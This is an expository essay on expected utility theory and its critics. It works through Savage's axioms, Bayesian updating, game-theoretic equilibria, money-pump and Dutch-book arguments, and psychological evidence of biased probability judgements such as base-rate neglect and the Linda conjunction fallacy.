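# Biased beliefs, limited calculation and interdependent choices: the case against modelling agents as expected-utility maximisers

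## What expected utility theory says about an agent

Expected utility theory is the standard model of choice under uncertainty in economics and the orthodox one in philosophy. Its agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and a utility to each possible outcome, which measures how much she wants it. She then picks the act with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes the theory's normative use, which concerns how people should decide, from its descriptive use, which concerns how they do. Most criticism is aimed at the descriptive use. Critics object that people's beliefs are biased and that nobody can calculate or introspect as well as the theory assumes. They also object that when people interact, the right belief for each person depends on what the others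 believe, so nobody can plan alone.

### A decision in numbers

Jeffrey, in *Savage's Omelet*, retells a kitchen problem from the statistician Leonard Savage. Five good eggs lie broken in a bowl, and a sixth sits unbroken beside it. The cook can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. These are her acts. Whether the egg is good or rotten is the state, the part of the world that affects the result and that she does not control. An act and a state together fix an outcome, and each outcome has a utility for her. With utilities invented for the purpose, the problem looks like this:

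| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette: 10 | no omelette: 0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 7 | five-egg omelette: 8 |

Write P(s) for the probability of state s, and u(a, s) for the utility of what act a produces in state s. The expected utility of the act is

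EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

An act's expected utility is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Using the saucer has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and throwing the egg away has 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1. So she breaks it into the bowl. Below a probability of 0.875 the saucer is better (at 0.8, by 8.6 to 8), and below one third she does best to throw the egg away.

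These utilities rank the outcomes and also reflect the cook's attitude to gambles. Replacing the 10 with 100 would preserve the ranking, but she would then risk the bowl on quite doubtful eggs. If a five-egg omelette is worth 8 to her, on a scale where six eggs are worth 10 and no omelette 0, she finds it exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the six-egg omelette and a 20% chance of nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits this way of measuring utility to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 would not change the cook's choices. For the same reason, an 8 for her and an 8 for someone else need not represent equal satisfaction.

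### Two theorems about preferences

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason why anyone's preferences between gambles should line up with averages, for the case in which the probabilities come with the options, as they do in a lottery. Without assuming anything about averages, they asked what an agent's preferences between lotteries must be like for her to maximise the expected value of some utility function.

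The modern statement of the theory has four conditions, or axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, make up *ordering*. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. *Continuity* means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to her as B. Many people balk at this when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

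The theory depends most heavily on the *independence* axiom. Suppose the agent likes B at least as much as A. Then, for any C, she must also like "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C". The reasoning is that she will never get both prizes. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but a lottery gives her only one of its prizes, so C cannot make B better or worse. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, found that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated this axiom. They assumed it implicitly by working with classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries, and its absence from the text confused readers for years. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published it in 1950, in the same journal issue.

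The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This describes the pattern of her preferences and doesn't require her to calculate expected utilities. Defenders of the theory rely on this point when they read it as saying that people choose "as if" they maximised expected utility.

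In most decisions, the agent is not given probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather records, but she has to judge how far they apply to today. Savage's 1954 theorem covers such cases by deriving both an agent's utilities and her probabilities from her preferences over acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. Her preferences between bets reveal her probabilities. For example, if she would rather win a prize on a coin landing heads than the same prize on it landing tails, she evidently thinks heads more likely. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function fits all such bets. Together with a utility function, which is again fixed except for its zero and unit, it represents her as maximising expected utility.

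Savage's first axiom is again ordering. He illustrated another principle, which he called the *sure-thing principle*, with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and would also buy if he knew the Republican would, so he buys. Savage thought that no other principle of decision, except perhaps ordering, was so readily accepted. He never made it an axiom, but Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, show how it underlies two of his formal postulates, P2 and P3. P2 applies to two acts that have the same outcome whenever some event E does not occur. It requires the agent's preference between them to stay the same if that shared outcome is replaced by any other shared outcome. P3 requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state.

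Nearly all decision theorists now use "sure-thing principle" to mean only P2. P2 plays the same role for subjective probabilities as the independence axiom does for given ones. Most alternatives to the theory relax P2, because people in experiments often violate both P2 and independence.

Savage's remaining axioms are more technical. One requires that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. The theorem also requires her to rank some strange acts, such as one that leaves her wet from walking in the rain even when it does not rain. Savage meant the theory for what he called small worlds, problems compact enough for the agent to survey in advance.

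### Learning from evidence

A probability function describes what an agent believes at one moment. Bayes' rule connects it to what she should believe after learning something. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the *prior*, the probability she gave the hypothesis before she saw the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

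Suppose the cook puts the sixth egg in a glass of water and it floats, and that 80% of rotten eggs float but only 10% of good ones do. Her prior probability that the egg was rotten was 0.1, so the probability that it would float was 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The probability that it is rotten is now 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47. The egg is still slightly more likely to be good than rotten, because good eggs are so much more common, but her best act changes from breaking it into the bowl to breaking it into the saucer. If she had started from even odds, the same test would have raised the probability of "rotten" to about 0.89, and her best act would have been to throw the egg away.

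In *From Wald to Savage*, Giocoli describes the rational agent of mainstream economics as someone who maximises subjective expected utility and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Economists call this combination Bayesian rationality.

### Games

Game theory deals with choices whose outcomes depend on other people, who, unlike the cook's egg, respond to what is expected of them. A *game* consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Payoffs are utilities. A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing the game; when each player moves once, without seeing the other's move, it is an act. *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict* (Frahm, 2016) quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson, who describes game theory as an extension of decision theory to two or more decision-makers, or even as "its essential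 logical fulfillment". Whether decision theory extends so smoothly to games is disputed.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters separately decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The row player's payoff comes first.

| Stag Hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Hunt hare | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q be the probability a hunter assigns to the other hunter going for the stag. Her expected payoff is 3q if she hunts the stag and 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q if she hunts the hare. Her *best response*, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what she believes about the other hunter, is therefore the stag when 3q exceeds 1 + q, that is, when q is above 1/2, and the hare when q is below 1/2. So far this is the same calculation as the cook's, except that she is uncertain about a person instead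 of an egg.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. The Stag Hunt has one equilibrium where both hunt the stag and another where both hunt hares, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag. A third equilibrium uses *mixed strategies*, which assign probabilities to a player's acts. In it, each hunts the stag with probability 1/2, which leaves the other indifferent between hunting the stag and hunting hares.

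Chicken has a different structure. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can yield or drive on.

| Chicken | Other yields | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver yields with probability q, yielding is worth 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q, and driving on is worth 7q. The two are equal at q = 2/3, and above that driving on is better. Confidence that the other player will cooperate is therefore a reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt but a reason to exploit him in Chicken. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver yields and the other drives on. In the mixed equilibrium, each yields with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 14/3, or about 4.7, and they crash one time in nine.

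In that last equilibrium, a driver whose opponent yields with probability 2/3 does equally well whatever he does, so he has no reason to yield with probability 2/3 rather than any other. The figure comes from his opponent's payoffs, because it makes the opponent indifferent too. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, interpreted the probabilities as each player's uncertainty about what the others will do, so that nobody has to randomise.

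Rationality by itself does not lead to an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, one hunter may hunt the stag because she expects the other to, while the other hunts the hare because she expects the first to hunt the hare. Each plays a best response to her own belief, but both beliefs are false, and the first hunter gets 0 while the second gets 2. *Common knowledge of rationality* is a stronger assumption: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Even this rules out nothing in the Stag Hunt. A hunter can sensibly choose the hare because she expects the other to, and expect that because she thinks the other expects it of her. The same reasoning can justify choosing the stag. According to Blume and Easley's *Rationality* (2007), Nash equilibrium also requires all the players' beliefs to be correct.

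### Three ways to depart from the theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), first divides the theory into components, including a utility function for consequences and a probability function. Models labelled "non-expected-utility" differ in which components they change.

Some models depart from expected utility theory in the agent's *beliefs*. A cook who can say only that the probability of the egg being good is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.95 has no single P(s) to put into the formula, so she gets no answer from it. Other models keep the probabilities but change how the agent *weighs outcomes*. This cook believes that the egg is rotten with probability 0.1 but weights the ruined omelette as if that probability were 0.2, so she chooses the saucer (8.6 against 8). Others change how the agent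 *chooses*. The cook's beliefs and weights may be orthodox, but she takes the first act that looks good enough, or she usually picks the best act but sometimes makes a mistake.

An agent with a mistaken belief can still maximise expected utility. If nine in ten eggs in a box are good but a cook thinks only half are, she will inspect an egg that a better-informed cook would break straight into the bowl. She is still maximising expected utility, given her belief.

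## The case for keeping expected utility

Defenders of expected utility can grant that people hold false beliefs and make choices without doing arithmetic. They argue that the theory still predicts choices well, that violating its axioms leaves the agent worse off, and that it applies to games without a new account of how players choose.

### Choosing as if

In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used expected utility to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed that over one range of wealth, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, so a person will pay to avoid risk. Over a higher range, each extra dollar adds more utility than the last, so the person will pay to take risks.

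Suppose, with invented numbers, that wealth of 0, 85, 99, 100 and 600 has utilities of 0, 9.5, 9.97, 10 and 50. Someone with wealth of 100 and a one-in-ten chance of losing it all has an expected utility of 9. Full insurance at a price of 15 gives her a utility of 9.5 for certain, so she buys it, although her average loss is only 10. If she faces no such risk, she will also pay 1 for a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising her wealth to 600. The ticket raises her expected utility from 10 to about 10.01, although it returns only about half its price on average.

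People do not consult a curve like this before buying a lottery ticket. Friedman and Savage raised this objection themselves, in a passage that Starmer (2004) quotes at length in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, and replied that it was beside the point. Their hypothesis was that people choose *as if* they knew the odds and compared expected utilities, and the only test they accepted was whether it predicted the relevant choices accurately enough. They compared the chooser to an expert billiard player, whose shots we could predict very well by supposing that he knows the equations for the paths of the balls and solves them instantly. He does not do this, but he would not be an expert unless his shots roughly matched the solutions.

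Friedman's 1953 essay on method extended the argument to firms. Managers may set prices by habit or guesswork, but firms whose habits happen to maximise returns grow and the others shrink, so the survivors look like maximisers. Friedman also thought that a hypothesis must specify where it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum is accurate for a ball dropped from a roof and useless for a feather. The air pressure is the same in both cases, so asking whether "there is no air" is a realistic assumption would not be enough to find the formula's limits.

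It may seem that "as if" makes the theory impossible to refute. But a utility function that represents someone's choices exists only if the choices obey the axioms, and some choices don't. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. Choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain money in the first problem and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. With money in thousands, the first choice requires

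u(500) > 0.10 · u(2500) + 0.89 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 · u(500) from both sides leaves 0.11 · u(500) > 0.10 · u(2500) + 0.01 · u(0). The second choice requires the reverse inequality, so no utility function fits both choices.

Savage made these choices himself when he first met the problem, but on reflection he decided that the second was a mistake and kept the axiom. That response is reasonable for someone who wants a theory to correct his decisions, but less so for someone who wants to predict decisions. Friedman and Savage had also argued in 1952 that the appeal of the axioms is indirect evidence for the theory, because people tend not to flagrantly violate principles they would not deliberately violate. Starmer uses Savage's own choices as a counterexample.

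Starmer thinks the argument could be rescued if markets push people towards the axioms, and there is a little evidence that they sometimes do. People usually ask much more to part with a thing than they would pay to get it, which standard preference theory does not predict. The gap narrows in repeated auctions whose rules make it best to bid one's true value. Blume and Easley find it reasonable to suppose that traders with incoherent probabilities either don't last in financial markets or are too few to affect prices much, though they treat this as a factual claim that needs testing. This kind of support is strongest for repeated choices in which mistakes lose money, and weak for choices such as a career.

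The as-if interpretation also has a problem with new situations because, as Blume and Easley note, a preference that only summarises observed choices implies nothing about a choice from a different set of options. In practice, economists assume that people have lasting beliefs and desires, and some add the effort of thinking to the theory to make it a more realistic description of how people think as well.

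### Preferences that cost money

A coffee drinker can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she prefers three lumps to one, because she can taste that difference and likes the sweeter cup. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses this example to ask whether such a cycle of preferences can be rational.

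Suppose she would pay 1 coin to swap any of these cups for one she prefers. She starts with a one-lump cup and 10 coins. A dealer offers to swap her cup for a three-lump cup for 1 coin, and she accepts. She then pays him a second coin to swap three lumps for two, and a third to swap two lumps for one. She now has the cup she started with and only 7 coins, and the dealer can repeat this series of trades, which is called a *money pump*.

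If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can protect herself by reasoning backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and 7 coins. Refusing the second would leave her with three lumps and 9 coins, which she prefers. She therefore stops after the first trade, having paid 1 coin for a cup she likes better than her original one.

Gustafsson accepts this reply and redesigns the pump so that foresight no longer helps. The dealer first asks for 1 coin to go away. If she refuses, he offers a free swap of her one-lump cup for a two-lump cup, and if she refuses again, for a three-lump cup. Any acceptance ends the dealing. She would accept the last swap because she prefers three lumps to one. At the first swap she would therefore be choosing between two lumps and three, and would take two. Refusing to pay would thus leave her with two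 lumps, and she would rather have one lump and a coin less. So she pays, although she could have kept the same cup for nothing by refusing every offer. A longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars from her in the same way.

The argument assumes that at each point she considers only what she can still get. Someone who stuck to an initial plan to refuse every offer would lose nothing. Gustafsson rejects this escape, which requires her, at the last offer, to turn down a cup she prefers for the sake of an earlier plan. The rarity of such dealers does not matter to the argument, because Gustafsson holds that a person's rationality cannot depend on the luck of never meeting one.

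Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. The argument for completeness needs more assumptions than the argument against cycles. For example, a person who has an apple may be unable to rank it against an orange, even if either comes with a charge of a coin or two. If a dealer offers her the orange for the apple, and then the apple back for the orange and a coin, she may accept both offers and lose a coin. But nothing compels her to accept both, and if she stops after the first trade, she has the orange and has lost no money.

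To compel her, Gustafsson adds a rule of caution: avoid a path that might leave you with something worse than you could have had by stopping, and cannot leave you with anything you prefer. The dealer then makes these offers in order, leaving as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep the apple and pay 1 coin.
2. Keep the apple and pay 2 coins.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay 1 coin.

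She might accept the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks paying a coin for an orange she could have had for nothing. Being cautious, she accepts the third. At the second offer she might either pay 2 coins or go on to the orange, since she cannot rank the two. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying 2 coins instead of 1 and cannot lead to anything she prefers to paying 1, so she pays 1.

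One objection is that she may know she always settles such cases by taking the orange, and so have nothing to be cautious about. Gustafsson again assumes, in reply, that only what she can still get should guide her, so a past habit of settling ties one way does not oblige her to do so now. Anyone who rejected that assumption in the coffee case can reject it here too. Starmer cites a 2001 result by Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden that preferences can violate most of the standard criteria and still be immune to money pumps. If Gustafsson's arguments are valid, agents with such preferences must break one of the assumptions or be immune only to a narrower class of pumps.

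The *Dutch book* is a similar argument about probabilities. Suppose someone thinks that rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.6 and that no rain also has a probability of 0.6. She will pay 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't. She pays 1.2 in total and gets back 1 whatever the weather. She can avoid this loss by making her probabilities add up to 1, though they may still be wildly wrong about the weather.

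Blume and Easley point out that both arguments are normative, although undergraduate textbooks often use money pumps to justify assuming that consumers have transitive preferences. Cyclic preferences can cost people money, which is a reason not to have them, but experiments are needed to find out whether people do have them.

### Other players as an uncertain event

In the Stag Hunt, what a hunter expects the other to do should depend on what she thinks he believes about her, which depends on what she thinks he thinks she believes, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi found a compact way to represent this regress in his 1967–68 papers on games in which players lack information about one another. He gave each player a *type*, which fixes her beliefs, including the probability she assigns to each of the other player's possible types.

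Here is a small example for the Stag Hunt, in which each hunter is either trusting or wary:

| Hunter's type | What she hunts | Probability that the other is trusting and hunts the stag | Probability that the other is wary and hunts hares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | stag | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wary | hare | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Hunting the stag is the best response when the other hunter does so with probability above 1/2, so both types choose correctly given their beliefs. The four numbers in the table also determine the hunters' beliefs about each other's beliefs, their beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without limit. For example, a trusting hunter thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the other hunter puts her chance of hunting the stag at 0.8, and a 0.2 probability that he puts it at only 0.3.

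Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, use this idea to turn any game with simultaneous moves into a separate Savage-style decision problem for each player. They start from the player's infinite list of beliefs. Earlier mathematicians had shown that if the levels of this list agree with one another, the list already determines a probability for every combination of the other players' acts and lists. The player therefore needs no additional beliefs about the others' entire lists, and she can put those probabilities into the ordinary expected utility formula.

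In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed a way to work out what rational players can do if their rationality is common knowledge. The procedure first deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief. It then deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the strategies that remain, and repeats this step until there are none left to delete. The remaining strategies are called *rationalizable*.

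Suppose that each hunter can also stay at home, which is worth 0.5 whatever the other does, or visit the other, which is worth 4 if the other is at home and 0 otherwise. Hunting hares is always worth at least 1, so staying at home is never a best response. Visiting is a best response for a hunter who thinks the other is probably at home. But if she knows that he is rational, she knows that he won't stay at home, so visiting is worth nothing and the only options left are hunting the stag and hunting hares.

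Tan and Werlang prove that this correspondence between levels of knowledge and rounds of deletion holds in general. A rational player's choice survives one round of deletion. If she also knows that everyone is rational, it survives two, and each further level of knowledge adds a round. Conversely, every strategy that survives all the rounds is a best response to some beliefs consistent with common knowledge of rationality. With three or more players, the result depends on whether a player may think that the others' choices are correlated. Bernheim and Pearce ruled this out, which requires the further assumption that it is common knowledge that the players act independently.

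*Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) states the theorem with common *belief* in rationality, meaning that each player is certain of it. For games with infinitely many strategies, the theorem was already known when payoffs are bounded and continuous. Zoble extends it to some discontinuous payoffs, provided that they are limits of continuous ones and that the strategies form a reasonably well-behaved space, such as the real line. Whether it holds for completely general games depends on the axioms of set theory. If the continuum hypothesis is true, some infinite game has a rationalizable strategy that no suitable beliefs support, but finite games are unaffected.

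Expected utility extends to games without changing the model of the agent, but it often predicts very little there. In the original Stag Hunt and in Chicken, for example, every strategy is rationalizable. To reach a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, Tan and Werlang add the assumption that each player knows the other's beliefs, and interpret a mixed strategy as one player's uncertainty about the other. With three players this is not enough, because two of them may disagree about what the third will do.

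### A common prior

In a 1987 paper, Robert Aumann got sharper predictions by restricting where the players' beliefs can come from. His solution is the *correlated equilibrium*, which is easiest to understand in terms of a signal.

Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes of Chicken other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only his own part. A driver told to drive on knows that the other was told to yield. Driving on brings him 7 and yielding would bring 6, so he obeys. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to drive on. Yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and driving on is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so he obeys too. Before the signal, each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. This is better than the 14/3 he would expect in the mixed equilibrium, and the drivers never crash.

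In general, let P be a probability distribution over combinations of everyone's acts. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every act a that P might assign to her, and every alternative b,

Σ P(others' acts | a) · uᵢ(a, others' acts) ≥ Σ P(others' acts | a) · uᵢ(b, others' acts)

where the sums run over everything the others might do. Each player learns her own act, updates P by Bayes' rule, and finds that no other act has a higher expected utility.

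Aumann argues that nobody has to build the device. Suppose all the players start with the same prior over everything relevant, including what each of them will do. Each then receives her own information, which tells her at least her own act, and each is rational whatever she learns. Then the inequality holds for every player, so the prior's distribution over their acts is a correlated equilibrium. Aumann thus derives an equilibrium from expected utility, Bayes' rule and a common prior. Tan and Werlang reach the same result from slightly weaker assumptions, which don't require players to be rational in every possible state of the world.

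The *common prior* assumption is that people's beliefs differ only because their information differs. The trusting and wary hunters satisfy it, since they could share a prior of 0.48 that both are trusting, 0.28 that both are wary, and 0.12 for each of the two mixed cases. A hunter who learns that she is trusting then gives the other a 0.48/0.60 = 0.8 chance of being trusting too, as in the table. These hunters will fail to coordinate 24% of the time, but neither is ever certain of something false.

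Savage's axioms do not imply a common prior. They give each person her own probability function, so two people can satisfy the axioms and still disagree about the probability of any uncertain event. In a debate with Harsanyi, the statistician Joseph Kadane and the social scientist Patrick Larkey rejected the idea that a rational player's beliefs about her opponents must meet any such extra condition. Tan and Werlang consider the common prior stronger than any of their earlier assumptions, and more plausible when players have met beforehand and agreed on a randomising device than when they have had no chance to coordinate.

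Without a common prior, common knowledge of rationality no longer implies a correlated equilibrium. Tan and Werlang note that if players may have different priors, and may think that others do, they may again choose any strategy that survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies. In Chicken, each driver may then be certain that the other will yield, so both drive on and crash, although both are maximising expected utility and their rationality is common knowledge.

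## The case from biased beliefs

Savage's axioms let each person hold her own probabilities. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested people's probability judgements by giving them short problems with known answers. People get many of them wrong, and they tend to make the same mistakes. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* describes this research, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began, as "a powerful blow to SEU [subjective expected utility] theory". But much of the evidence concerns mistaken beliefs, and someone with mistaken beliefs can still maximise expected utility.

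### Neglecting the base rate

A cab hits someone at night and drives off. The city's cabs are 85% Green and 15% Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and the court finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds. The prior odds of Blue to Green are 15 to 85. The *likelihood ratio* compares how often the witness says "Blue" when the cab is Blue (80%) with how often he says it when the cab is Green (20%). Multiplying the two gives

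(0.15 / 0.85) × (0.80 / 0.20) = 12/17

so the probability that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or about 41%. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, report that the median answer and the most common answer were both 80%. Those subjects took the witness's accuracy as the answer and ignored the 15%, which psychologists call the *base rate*. When the problem left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%, so they understood what the base rate meant.

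Experts make the same mistake. In a 1978 study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard estimated the chance that a person who had tested positive for a disease actually had it. They knew only that the disease affects one person in 1,000 and that the test gives a false positive 5% of the time. The right answer is about 2%, if the test never misses a case. Almost half of the group said 95%, and only 11 gave the right answer.

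People use base rates more when they see a cause behind them. In another version of the taxicab problem, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. Bayes' rule still gives 41%, but the median answer was 60%. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people take the new figure as a sign that Green drivers are reckless, whereas they infer nothing about any particular cab from the old one.

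Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested these claims with a formula that allows for different degrees of neglect:

log posterior odds = α · log prior odds + β · log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both α and β to 1. A person gives the base rate too little weight if α is below 1, and the new evidence too little weight if β is below 1. In the taxicab problem, α = 0 and β = 1 produce the typical answer of 80%. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the prior odds of 0.176 become their square root, 0.42. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1.68, or a probability of about 63%. The 60% that people gave in the accident version corresponds to an α of about 0.57.

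Grether confirmed that subjects neglected base rates when they were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but the evidence for other subjects was less clear. El-Gamal and Grether later found that Bayes' rule best explained how subjects at four universities updated their beliefs. Ignoring the prior was the second-best explanation, and giving it too much weight was the third.

### Weak and strong evidence

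Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed the experiments on updating and concluded that people usually infer too little from new evidence (β is below 1 in Grether's formula). But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that in the simplest of these experiments, where subjects see a single signal, it was always at least 60% accurate. They suspected that people would infer too much from weaker signals.

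In an online experiment, 500 people were told that a computer had chosen one of two decks of cards with equal probability. One deck contained more diamonds, and the other contained more spades in the same proportion. Each person saw a card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. Since the decks were equally likely beforehand, neglecting the base rate could not affect the answers.

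The results fit a simple curve. Let S be the true strength of the evidence, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On average, people responded as if the strength were 0.88 × S^0.76. If 52.5% of the cards in one deck are diamonds, drawing a diamond should raise the probability that it came from that deck from 50% to 52.5%, but on this curve the probability rises to about 53.8%. If the proportion is 90%, the probability should rise to 90% but reaches only about 83%. Overreaction changes to underreaction at a proportion of about 64%, which explains why experiments with stronger signals had mostly found underreaction.

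Augenblick and colleagues think that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how far to revise their beliefs, so they give a more moderate response. Subjects who said they were less certain of their answers did show a stronger effect. A follow-up experiment with unequal priors found only modest neglect of base rates, much less than in the taxicab problem. This may be because the subjects made a series of judgements, a condition in which Tversky and Kahneman had already identified that people give base rates more weight.

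The same pattern appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning at different points in a game. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

In betting and financial markets, nobody knows the right probability at each moment, so Augenblick and colleagues used a property that Bayesian beliefs have whatever the evidence. The sum of the squared changes in a belief, from the start until the truth is known, must on average equal the starting uncertainty, which is p(1 − p) for a probability p. For example, someone begins at 0.5, sees a signal that is 60% accurate, and then learns the truth. If she moves to 0.6 or 0.4 after the signal, as Bayes' rule requires, the sum averages 0.25, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5. If she overreacts and moves to 0.7 or 0.3, it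 averages 0.29.

Prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index moved too much when the options had months to run, but by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks before expiry. Prices of bets on sporting events followed broadly the same pattern. Both markets involve real money, so one might expect competition to correct such errors. However, prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they measure traders' beliefs only indirectly.

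### Maximising with the wrong probabilities

Suppose that the Blue company's insurer can settle the victim's claim for 50 or go to court, where it will pay 100 if the cab was Blue and nothing if it was Green. An insurer that thinks the cab was Blue with probability 0.41 expects to pay 41 in court, so it refuses to settle. One that thinks the probability is 0.80 expects to pay 80, so it settles. The second insurer has misjudged the evidence, but it still maximises expected utility given its belief.

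The typical answers to the taxicab problem are even consistent with one another as probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked a separate group how likely the witness was to say "Blue", and the median answer was 0.15, although the correct figure is 0.29. Suppose someone holds all three typical beliefs, giving a probability of 0.15 that the cab is Blue, 0.15 that the witness will say so, and 0.80 that he is right if he does. These numbers would follow from Bayes' rule if the witness mistook only about 3.5% of Green cabs for Blue ones. He actually mistakes 20% of them, so she is wrong about him, but her probabilities are coherent and she could bet on them without violating any of Savage's axioms.

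Augenblick and colleagues describe a similar case in an earlier version of their paper. Subjects could buy up to three cards before guessing which deck they came from. They bought too many when the cards were weak evidence and too few when the cards were strong evidence. Maximisers who misjudged how informative the cards were would do the same.

Updating badly can still cost a person money. Suppose she knows in advance that a report of "Blue" should raise her probability that the cab was Blue to 0.41, but she jumps to 0.80 when she hears it. Before the witness speaks, she sells a bookmaker, for 0.41, a bet that pays 1 if the cab was Blue. The sale is cancelled if the witness says "Green". If the witness says "Blue", she buys the bet back for 0.80. The payouts cancel, so she loses 0.39 whatever the colour of the cab. By adding a side bet on the witness's report, the bookmaker can ensure that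 she loses about 0.11 whatever the witness says.

An agent can maximise expected utility at each moment even if she does not update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Grether presents his experiments as a test of whether expected utility describes people well, but his parameters α and β, which both equal 1 under Bayes' rule, measure only how people update. If either differs from 1, this undermines Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, which requires Bayesian rationality. It does not undermine expected utility on its own, and some models of games keep the assumption that agents maximise expected utility and change only their beliefs.

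### When beliefs are not probabilities

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This is the *conjunction rule*, and people who break it commit the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second description.

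No probability function can make Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The probability that she is a bank teller is the probability that she is a feminist bank teller plus the probability that she is a non-feminist one, and the second can't be negative. An agent who ranks the two options this way has no coherent P(s) to put into the expected utility formula.

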